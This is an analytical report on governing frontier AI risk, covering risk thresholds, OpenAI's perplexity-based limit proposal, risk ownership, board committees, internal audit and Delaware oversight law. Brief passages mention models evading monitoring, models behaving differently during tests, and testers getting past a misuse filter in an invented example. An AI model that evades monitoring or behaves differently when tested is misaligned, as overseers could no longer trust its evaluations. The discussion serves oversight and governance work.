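The limit applies to added risk, which matters because the world in this example already bears a risk of 1 in 10,000 without the model. A limit of that size on total risk would leave no room for the model to add any. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer a limit on added risk where AI makes an existing danger worse, provided that the limit is an absolute amount. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

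### Should a risk threshold decide or only inform?

Because these estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on a risk threshold to decide whether to release a model. They would use it mainly earlier, to choose capability thresholds. In the invented example, a multiplier of 2 would use up the whole limit. Before training, the company would ask experts which abilities would give attackers that much help and design a test for them. The passing score on that test becomes the capability threshold. When the model is ready, the company runs the test, which is much easier than estimating the probability of a disaster at that stage.

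US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use overall safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements. In most industries, though, companies compare each activity's estimated risk directly with the limit. Koessler and colleagues would allow this direct comparison for AI as an additional check, in case the capability thresholds are wrong or out of date.

In both uses, they want the risk threshold to inform decisions without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too lax, because the capability has large benefits or the estimates look unreliable. Campos and colleagues are stricter, since their method requires a developer to stop if it cannot meet the required level of control.

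The disagreement is about how far to trust the estimates. Koessler and colleagues have the better argument, because Campos and colleagues admit that the estimates aren't yet reliable enough for the rule they propose. But flexibility returns the decision to the company, which has the most to gain from a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest a way to address this. Crossing the threshold could oblige the company either to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release, or to run more tests with outside evaluators. A doubtful estimate would then lead to a second opinion, and the company's managers could not simply ignore it.

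### Why NIST sets no limit

NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance because acceptable risk varies with context, organisations have different priorities and resources, and businesses, governments and academics are still debating how to weigh harms against benefits. There is also no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk. Measurements can be "oversimplified, gamed, lack critical nuance", and what assessors find in a laboratory may differ from what happens in use. A limit is of little help if two competent assessors can examine the same system and disagree by a factor of ten.

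These are good reasons not to set one numerical limit for every AI system. A single limit would make little sense for both a hospital's summarising tool and a film recommender. The reasons are weaker for the few harms that could kill thousands of strangers, because the harm a nerve agent attack does to its victims doesn't depend on the priorities and resources of the company that trained the model.

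NIST warns that a failure to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. A company that cannot estimate a risk therefore can't treat it as zero, and it still has to decide whether to release the model. If the company releases it, it accepts some level of risk, even if no one has written that level down.

### Arguments for an explicit limit, and objections

A written limit is useful mainly because the company chooses it before it knows the result. Once a company has spent heavily on training a model, its managers have a strong incentive to conclude that the model's risk is acceptable. A limit also directs attention to harm to people outside the company. If it uses the same units for different dangers, the company can see whether it is spending heavily on preventing cyberattacks while neglecting a larger biological risk, though Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates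 could show this without a limit. Finally, a limit leaves engineers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule requiring a particular filter may be obsolete within a year.

Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable risk estimates the main problem with this approach. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody fully understands how the models work or why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Better records of near misses and small accidents would improve the estimates, but only slowly.

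Critics also object that a company required to stay below a limit will produce estimates that put it there. In the invented example, the company needs safeguards that remove 75% of the added risk if the estimated multiplier is 5, and none if it is 2. An expert who wanted to please the company could lower the estimate from 5 to 2 without saying anything obviously false. Regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. They could also have a different assessor estimate how much the model helps with each step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step will find it harder to steer the final answer.

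A related worry is false precision. A requirement of 75% looks measured, but it may be the product of three guesses. The remedy is to publish the range as well as the best guess, and to decide in advance which end to compare with the limit. A cautious company would require the high estimate to fall below the limit. This would give it a reason to improve its estimates, because narrowing the range could bring the high estimate below the limit and allow a release.

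Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should say which effects of general-purpose AI count. They accept the argument, which some people make by comparing AI with electricity, that developers cannot foresee every use or answer for every consequence. They think limits are most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the person who misuses the model. That would cover a terrorist who gets instructions from a chatbot, but not job losses caused by the chatbot.

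### Should the company or the public set the limit?

A company has a claim to set the risk threshold because it knows its own model best, but it earns the revenue while people outside the company bear much of the risk. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and they point out that airlines and aircraft makers do not choose the acceptable frequency of crashes themselves. Koessler and colleagues also call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds.

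In practice, too, only someone with authority over all the companies can set the baseline for measuring added risk and divide the total risk among them. Ten companies could each stay within their limits by adding 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster, yet together expose the public to an added risk of about 1 in 1,000. A company can also argue that its rivals will release similar models anyway, so its own adds almost nothing. If every company reasons like this, each can appear harmless while the total risk keeps rising.

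Public authorities have mostly not set risk tolerances, and even the EU's code of practice leaves developers to write their own criteria for accepting risk. In the meantime, Campos and colleagues want each developer to set and document a tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. This is a reasonable stopgap. A company will probably set itself a generous limit, but outsiders can at least criticise a documented limit, which they can't do while it is only implicit in the company's choice of safeguards.

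### The limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026

In late 2026, the developers began to argue in public about limits that they might adopt together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested basing these limits on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Models learn to do this in the first stage of training, from a huge body of text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Lower is better for both.

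Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

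On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would loosen them as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and they say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance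 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

This is a capability threshold paired with required safeguards. It resembles the last three steps of Campos and colleagues' method without the first two, because OpenAI has neither stated a tolerable level of harm nor modelled how a given perplexity would lead to it. Omitting those steps means the limit would not depend on guesses about how often terrorists succeed, since developers can measure perplexity far more precisely than the probability of a disaster. But it also means nobody can show that one value is safe and another dangerous.

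Even the measurement is not straightforward. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If one company splits a sentence into 10 tokens and another splits it into 20, each of the 20 is easier to predict. Anthropic's models would therefore appear closer to the limit even if they predicted the whole sentence equally well. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily create a shared set of texts for testing all companies.

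Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

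Kaplan also argued that companies could evade the limit with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains as capable as before. In an extreme case described by Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this immediately, but they might struggle to tell whether a subtler change in the training data was meant to evade the limit.

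The third drawback is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit meant as a safety measure could steer developers towards a more dangerous way of improving models.

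Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. If the limit were later relaxed, or if a company broke it, those discoveries could allow very rapid progress. They also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn one of today's first-stage models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would provide some extra time and create a standard that others could improve.

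Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the overall ability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring comes closest to what Altman and Brockman want to limit first, and a developer could test for it directly, without relying on perplexity.

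## Which executive should answer for a model's risks?

Whatever a developer measures, someone has to decide from the results whether to release the model. In the earlier example, a company's new model helps amateur chemists much more than expected. The research team knows what the model can do, the product team knows who will use it, and the security team knows how easily someone could steal it. The lawyers know what the law allows, and the policy team knows what the company has promised governments. Even if each team does its job well, the company can release the model without anyone having decided that the overall risk is acceptable.

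Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes how gaps in responsibility for AI risks arise. Sometimes nobody is responsible for a risk, especially a diffuse one that belongs to no single product. Sometimes two teams each assume the other is handling it, or the person in charge lacks the expertise, information or time to manage it. Schuett observes that safety, ethics and policy teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, though they may seem natural candidates. Schuett can only speculate about how many AI incidents these gaps cause, because there is no public data.

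### Four meanings of "responsible"

When people say that someone is responsible for a model's risks, they may mean any of four jobs.

| Job | What it involves | Who might do it for the chemistry model |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Testing the model and building its safeguards | Research engineers and security staff |
| Owning the risk | Keeping a particular risk within its limit for as long as the model is in use | The head of product |
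| Approving the release | Deciding on a given day whether the model may go out | The chief executive |
| Answering afterwards | Explaining what happened to the board, a regulator or a court, and bearing the consequences | The head of product for the risk, the chief executive for the approval |

The risk owner remains responsible for a model's risks after launch, when the people who approved the release have moved on to other decisions. If users find a way around the model's filter six months later, the owner has to notice the problem and either fix it or withdraw the model. The owner can hand the testing to a contractor but still has to explain the outcome.

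A committee can approve a model's release, but it is a poor choice to own the model's risks. If a problem arises outside working hours, nobody knows which member to call, and after an accident each member can claim to have relied on the others. NIST doesn't rule out committee ownership, since it makes "executive leadership" responsible as a group.

Schuett gives ultimate responsibility for managing AI risks to the executive who runs product development or research, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer. Schuett generally advises against splitting this responsibility between several executives, because that can dilute it. The head of product is a sensible choice because they can change the design, delay the launch or pay for better safeguards, and an executive without those powers could do little about the risks. But the head of product usually has a lot to gain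 from an early release, so other people need to check the release decision.

### The Three Lines Model

The usual way to organise those checks is the Three Lines Model, which NIST mentioned in its draft profile under the older name "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the current version in 2020. It assigns roles as follows:

- **The first line** provides the product and manages its risks. In an AI company, this means the researchers, the product teams and their managers, up to the executive in charge.
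- **The second line** gives the first line expert help, monitors how it manages risk, and challenges it. This is the central risk function, often together with legal and compliance staff.
- **The third line** is internal audit. It checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

Whether a team is first or second line depends on its powers as well as its name. Schuett counts lawyers as first line if they have to ensure that the company complies with the law, and as second line if they only advise.

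Banking supervisors proposed something similar in 1999, and the model spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed the model. The figure excludes those who had never heard of it, so the true share was probably lower. As of 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted the model, although the technology companies did seem to have internal auditors.

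Critics of the model, whose arguments Schuett also reviews, say that the first line often earns more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line may lack the skill to challenge specialists, or work so closely with them that it adopts their attitudes. It may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Some critics think that extra layers give a false sense of security, since "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett accepts that these shortcomings are real but doesn't think they discredit the model as a whole. The last criticism is a good reason to name one owner for each risk, because the model by itself only assigns roles to groups.

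### One release decision, step by step

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company may release the chemistry model only if its filter stops at least 75% of attempts to get help with a nerve agent. The launch is three weeks away.

First-line engineers test the filter by imitating attackers in 40 attempts, and it stops all of them. This gives 95% confidence that the filter stops at least 92% of attempts like theirs. The head of product, who owns the risk of misuse, proposes to go ahead.

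The central risk function then challenges the result. Its staff notice that none of the engineers is a chemist, so they hire some chemists, who get past the filter in 6 of 20 attempts, which means it stopped only 70%. The head of product objects, correctly, that 20 attempts are too few to distinguish 70% from 80%. The chief risk officer replies that the company has to show that the filter meets the limit and hasn't yet done so.

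If they can't agree, the company needs a rule that it wrote beforehand. A power for the chief risk officer to suspend the launch fits the Three Lines Model better than a full veto, because the second line in that model advises and challenges but leaves the decisions to others. The chief risk officer could not approve a release, but could stop one until the chief executive decides. The chief executive could overrule the objection only in writing, with reasons, and the board would receive both the written objection and the chief executive's reasons. For the gravest risks, the company might want the board to have the final say.

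In this case the engineers improve the filter, and the chemists get through once in 40 new attempts. This result gives 95% confidence that the filter stops at least 88% of such attempts. The head of product signs a statement accepting the residual risk, the chief risk officer withdraws the objection, and the chief executive approves the release.

Internal auditors take no part in the decision because they will have to judge it later. They check whether the filter in use is the one the chemists tested and whether the company followed its own rule. To do this, they need a file with the model version, the limit, every test result including the bad one, the objection and the reply, the dated signatures, and the conditions under which the company would withdraw the model. Leaving out the bad result would make the decision look easy and unquestioned.

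### The chief risk officer and the central risk function

The chief risk officer normally leads the central risk function and, in Schuett's design, reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The function's staff write policies and templates, train other employees, and track measures such as the number of incidents. Schuett advises large technology companies to have their existing risk teams cover AI, since a separate team could blur responsibility again. Those teams have mostly dealt with dangers to the business, such as lawsuits, and would have to learn to consider harm to people outside the company. A smaller laboratory could create a team or give the task to one or more people.

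The chief risk officer and the risk owner are separate roles that are easy to confuse. Murray and colleagues ask for an officer responsible for all risk management, which, read literally, would let the head of product claim that misuse was someone else's problem. Schuett is more precise and makes the chief risk officer the single point of accountability for the risk management process. The head of product should answer for the filter failing because they cut its budget, while the chief risk officer should answer for it failing because nobody in the risk function checked whether the testers knew chemistry.

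Murray and colleagues also ask that the officer be kept out of product development. Doing both jobs would create a conflict of interest. An officer who had promised customers a launch in March would have to judge in February whether the model was safe, and a pay package tied to sales would make the conflict worse. The officer's staff would also be challenging their own boss. Banks have had this problem even with separate departments, when risk staff worked too closely with the people making the profits.

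An officer outside product development is more independent but knows less about the model and depends on the developers for information. The company can reduce this problem by giving the risk function direct access to raw test results and some testers of its own. In the invented example, the chief risk officer learned about the weak filter only because the risk function could hire its own chemists.

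Some AI developers name an official in their own frameworks. Two public regimes require institutions to name individuals, though for very different purposes.

### Named managers in British finance

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime grew out of a parliamentary inquiry into banking, which reported in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It has applied to banks since 2016, and regulators later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

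A person needs a regulator's approval before taking a senior management post. The firm must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities, and banks must also keep a map showing how all the responsibilities fit together. Below that level, firms certify each year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Basic rules of conduct apply to nearly all staff.

If a firm breaks the rules, the regulator can take action against the senior manager in charge of the area where the breach happened, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but moved the burden of proof to the regulator in 2016.

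TSB's case shows how this works for technology. In 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly. A company owned by TSB's Spanish parent built and ran the system. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier adequately, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Regulators had already fined the bank itself £48.65 million.

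The regime has no separate post for AI. Regulators raised the idea in 2022, but most respondents thought the existing structure was sufficient. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority explained that the senior manager for each business area is responsible for any use of AI in that area. The chief operations officer is generally responsible for technology systems, and the chief risk officer is responsible for the overall risk controls. If a bank uses approved internal models to calculate its capital, the Prudential Regulation Authority also expects it to make a senior manager responsible for model risk. The authority's definition of a model includes those with qualitative outputs, so it could cover systems that write text.

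If a chatbot gives borrowers false information, at least three people could be involved: the head of lending, the chief operations officer and the chief risk officer. Their statements of responsibilities should settle who answers for what, but may not if the bank wrote them before it had a chatbot. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to clarify by the end of the year who should be accountable for harm caused by AI. The government had proposed in 2025 to reduce the regime's paperwork while keeping senior managers individually accountable.

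### Chief AI officers in US federal agencies

The US government requires its agencies to have a chief AI officer. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, each agency had 60 days to appoint one. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *White House mandates AI leadership at federal agencies*, these officers oversee the adoption of AI and ensure that the agency complies with its risk management rules. The memo replaced one from the Biden administration that had also required such officers.

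The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) redefines federal agencies' chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of "layers of bureaucracy". The memo itself tells them to "champion their agency's AI goals", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. But they can also waive safeguards, such as testing before deployment, for a particular "high-impact" use of AI, one that significantly affects people's rights or safety. They must justify the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office.

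An official whose job is to spread AI therefore decides when an agency may skip a precaution. Murray and colleagues want to prevent companies from combining these roles. One advantage of combining them is that the person who promotes a system can't easily disown it when it fails. But the agency then needs someone else to challenge that person's decisions. In the Three Lines Model, such a chief AI officer is closer to the first line than to a chief risk officer.

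People also leave these posts. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, from October 2026, covers 27 former officers. If a system harms people two years after its approval, the officer who answers for it may never have seen the original waiver, so a written handover matters at least as much as a named officer. The officer's title may also change. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department extended the government's new term "super intelligence" to official titles in October 2026.

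### Who answers for generative AI in US banks?

US banks have long had detailed guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking regulators replaced their main 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as good practice to specify which individuals are responsible for developing, validating and monitoring a model. It also recommends "effective challenge" by experts with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get changes made, which are qualities a second line needs.

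However, the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic models can take actions by themselves.) The guidance does cover older kinds of AI, such as models that estimate whether a borrower will default, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

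The regulators leave each bank to choose suitable controls for a chatbot through its own risk management and governance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and Stanley's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) both conclude that generative AI remains subject to the general expectations that apply to all banks. By June 2026 examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The bank therefore has to answer for its chatbot, but nobody outside the bank has said which executive must do so.

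One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has since filled part of the gap. On 4 November 2026 it gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework lists sixteen areas for examiners to consider, including governance and accountability (OCC, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, and may require approval at important stages. Internal reports may also list the owners.

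This is more specific than anything in NIST's profile, because it separates the executive from the owner of a particular use. But "may" creates no duty, and the law firm notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require a bank to set a separate risk appetite (roughly, its risk tolerance) for AI. A good argument for this is that a false loan offer is a compliance problem whether a chatbot or a clerk wrote it, and the executive in charge of lending should not be able to pass it to an AI department. The drawback is that a bank might never add up the risks of one model that it uses in lending, payments and customer service.

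The OCC supervises only some banks. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use.

A US regulator can pursue an individual banker for unsafe practices but may first have to work out who was in charge, whereas a British regulator can start from the statement of responsibilities.

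### When a supplier built the model

Most organisations that use generative AI buy it from someone else. The medical director of the hospital in the earlier examples can't inspect or retrain the model behind the summarising tool. NIST acknowledges that people in charge of one part of an AI system's life often can't fully see or control the others.

The medical director decides which wards use the tool, whether doctors must also read the full record, and when to switch it off. These choices can matter more than the model. The OCC says a simple program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Similarly, a tool that summarises a patient's prescriptions is much less dangerous than one that can cancel them, even if both run on the same supplier's model. The hospital, not the supplier, chooses between them, so the hospital's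 executive should answer for that choice.

US bank regulators take a similar view of models bought from suppliers. The Federal Reserve recognises that a supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank, or an outside expert, should check that the product works for the bank's purpose and keep monitoring the results. This guidance excludes generative AI, but its approach is easy to apply there. The hospital can run the tool on its own past records and count the missing allergies without knowing how the model works.

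That result holds only for the version tested. If the supplier installs a new model overnight, the medical director may be answering for a tool that nobody at the hospital has examined. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of changes and report known faults promptly. Under Govern 6.2, NIST also calls for a plan in case a high-risk third-party system fails. The hospital's plan would let doctors go back to reading the full records the same day.

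The supplier remains responsible for what only it can control, such as how it trained the model. But two companies can overlook a risk between them, just as two teams can. The supplier may assume that the hospital will test the tool on handwritten notes, while the hospital assumes that the supplier already has. Each side should name a person responsible for each important risk, and the two should compare their lists before launch. A clinic with twelve staff needs much less. Its senior doctor can own the risk, and a colleague who did not choose the tool can check the results.

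### Scapegoats, caution and officers without power

The most common objection to naming one person is that it produces a scapegoat. A disaster may result from dozens of reasonable decisions and a bad incentive set by the board, and dismissing the head of product would leave that incentive in place. Hindsight also makes ignored warnings look clearer than they were. British regulators address part of this objection by examining whether the manager took reasonable steps, and they can punish the firm as well. TSB was fined about 600 times as much as its former chief information officer. A good file also protects executives who objected in writing, because they can prove it. A company can still quietly blame someone before any regulator arrives, so the board should see the file before it accepts the chief executive's account.

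A second worry is excessive caution. An officer who may lose a career over a harmful release, but suffers nothing when a useful one is late, has a reason to keep withholding approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) raised a similar concern when it criticised the previous administration's "risk-averse approach". Making the head of product the risk owner helps, because that executive also gains from a successful release. A written limit helps too, since someone who approves a model within the limit can point to it later. For a nerve agent, some bias towards caution is worth having. The objection is stronger for the summarising tool, because tired doctors also miss allergies, and a six-month delay could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The hospital should make the medical director answer for both harmful approvals and harmful delays.

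Finally, a company can appoint a chief risk officer and give the officer no power. This may be worse than having none, because the title reassures outsiders. The bank regulators' idea of effective challenge requires influence as well as expertise and independence, so outsiders can ask whether the officer sees the raw test results, has a budget for independent testing, can suspend a release, and can speak to the board without the chief executive present. They can also ask who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can do so alone, the officer may hesitate to suspend a launch that the chief executive wants.

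## What would board oversight of AI risk consist of?

If the chief executive alone can dismiss the chief risk officer, the board can require its own consent for the dismissal, because it hires the chief executive and can remove them. If the chief executive overrules an objection to a release, only the board can reverse that decision. Shareholders elect the directors and could replace them, but rarely fast enough to stop a launch.

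The board can also approve the risk tolerance. Suppose managers at the company with the chemistry model set the filter's 75% minimum themselves. When the chemists' first result comes in at 70%, the managers can lower the minimum to 65%. If the board had approved the minimum, they would have to ask to change it, and the directors would learn from the request that something had gone wrong. Managers usually propose the figure, the risk function comments on it, and the board questions both before it agrees.

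Finally, the board can demand information that has not passed through management. The chief executive's slides about the chemistry model might be accurate and still omit the six attempts in which the chemists got past the filter. A director can ask the chief risk officer for the raw results or call one of the chemists.

Directors meet only a few times a year, so they set the rules for releasing models, check that managers follow them, and decide the few cases that must go to the board under those rules.

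### A working risk committee

A full board also has to deal with accounts, strategy, pay and acquisitions, so it usually gives the detailed work on risk to a committee. One existing model is a 2014 Federal Reserve rule that requires the parent company of a large US bank to have a risk committee with a written charter. The committee must keep full records, and it must meet and receive reports from the chief risk officer at least quarterly. Its chair must be independent of the company, and at least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex firm. Murray and colleagues asked NIST for a shorter version of these requirements, and the White House accord of September 2026 also has a provision on a board committee.

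Independent committee members have no job at the company, no close relatives in its management and no large contracts with it. Managers should attend to answer questions and then leave, so that the committee can speak privately to the chief risk officer and the staff who ran the tests. The committee also needs its own budget, because the chief executive may refuse to pay for outside experts such as chemists.

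The charter should set out how to handle disagreement over pausing work. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that companies specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can authorise an override. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, also suggests that before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should model how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, promises to customers and executives' pay. If such a delay would cause a financial crisis, the committee could rarely use its power to order one.

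A committee that meets every three months sees about one major model release per meeting, based on the interval of roughly 110 days given in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). If staff discover a danger the day after a meeting, the committee might not hear about it for 13 weeks, so its charter needs triggers for urgent reports. The triggers below are invented examples for the chemistry company.

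| Event | Who tells the committee | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Outside chemists get past the filter in more than 25% of attempts | Chief risk officer | Within 24 hours |
| The chief executive overrules an objection to a release | Chief executive and chief risk officer, separately | Before the release |
| Someone steals the model | Head of security | At once |
| Managers cancel or shorten a planned test | Head of internal audit | Within a week |

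Staff can recognise each of these events without judging how bad it is. If the charter requires reports only of "serious" incidents, a manager with a launch deadline has a reason to classify an incident as not serious. The list also has to be short, or directors will stop reading the alerts.

Most organisations that use generative AI do not need a new board committee to oversee it. Many hospital boards, for example, already have a committee for the quality and safety of care, which should oversee a tool that summarises patient records along with infections and surgical errors. The committee would want to know how many allergies the tool omitted in the last quarter and whether anyone was harmed.

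### Internal audit as the board's source of information

Non-executive directors, those with no management job at the company, work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The executives may tell them what they seem to want to hear. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes to deal with this through internal audit, which reports to the board and not to management. (AI researchers also use "internal audit" for any check that a company runs on itself, which is a much looser idea.)

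The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that estimate. The chief risk officer at the chemistry company can report that the improved filter stopped 39 of 40 attempts. An auditor would check whether the chemists could choose their own methods and whether anyone discarded failed runs.

Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests might mislead the board. The developer may never have tested for a particular ability. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who built the model often test it themselves and may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Most tests also record only how a model behaves, so they would become unreliable if models learned to behave differently during tests. Auditors can examine how the company chose its tests and attend discussions of the results. They can also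 hire outsiders to test the company's security by attacking it.

Auditors can also check whether the company follows its own safety policy. Schuett worries that staff who want to avoid an expensive pause would comply only superficially. A director could hardly tell superficial compliance from real compliance by reading a finished report. An auditor who attended the meetings and interviewed the engineers would be more likely to notice. An engineer afraid of being fired for raising a concern could also take it to the auditor.

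Schuett concedes that audits slow work, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the arrangement depends on auditors skilled enough to spot bad practice. The last problem is acute for AI because few people know how to both audit a company and test a language model.

Gomez and colleagues suggest ways around this problem, starting by separating audits of the model, audits of the systems around it, such as security and monitoring, and audits of governance, such as the rules for releases and overrides. A finding that the filter works requires scarce specialists and goes out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new ways past it. Governance changes slowly, and ordinary auditors already know how to examine it. So a company with no auditor who understands chemistry could start by checking whether every override last year was reported to the board. For the technical work,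 Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This keeps the most sensitive information inside the company and makes the findings more credible.

Using public information, Schuett found no sign that the leading developers had an internal audit function or a board risk committee. OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up board committees on safety, but there is less evidence of progress on audit. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that developers paid outsiders to test particular abilities and safeguards, but saw little evidence of independent checks on the developers' governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. Without such checks, a board committee has to rely on the managers it oversees for information about both.

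### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

If a company is incorporated in Delaware, as most large US companies are, its directors have a duty to oversee the company. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both incorporated there. The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that had to pay about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In 1996 a Delaware judge wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, but that such a claim would be among the hardest in corporate law to win.

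The state's Supreme Court confirmed the test in 2006. Directors breach the duty if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Either way, the shareholder who sues must show bad faith, not just negligence. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people it has harmed.

For two decades judges dismissed nearly all shareholder claims of failed board oversight early, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it, although managers had received a series of alarming test results. Blue Bell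 answered that it had complied with food regulations. The court reasoned that managers' compliance with regulations did not show that the board had tried to oversee food safety, which the court called "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

The Boeing case followed in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the audit committee focused on financial risk, and the directors accepted management's assurances after the first crash. The court again let the case proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In both cases, shareholders used each company's records to show what the board hadn't discussed.

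This reasoning extends easily to a developer whose main product could help someone make a nerve agent, because the risk of dangerous misuse is about as central to its business as the risk of listeria is to an ice cream maker's. If the developer's board had no committee, regular reports or agenda time for that risk, it would closely resemble Blue Bell's board.

But both cases involved industries under detailed safety law, and judges have been much more reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that no law covers. After hackers used SolarWinds software to break into thousands of organisations, shareholders sued, complaining that the company's board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the company hadn't broken any law. The duty on an AI developer's directors therefore probably becomes stronger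 as legislatures pass AI safety laws. A hospital company is already subject to many patient safety laws, so its directors could face a claim if they ignored repeated warnings about the summarising tool, even without an AI statute.

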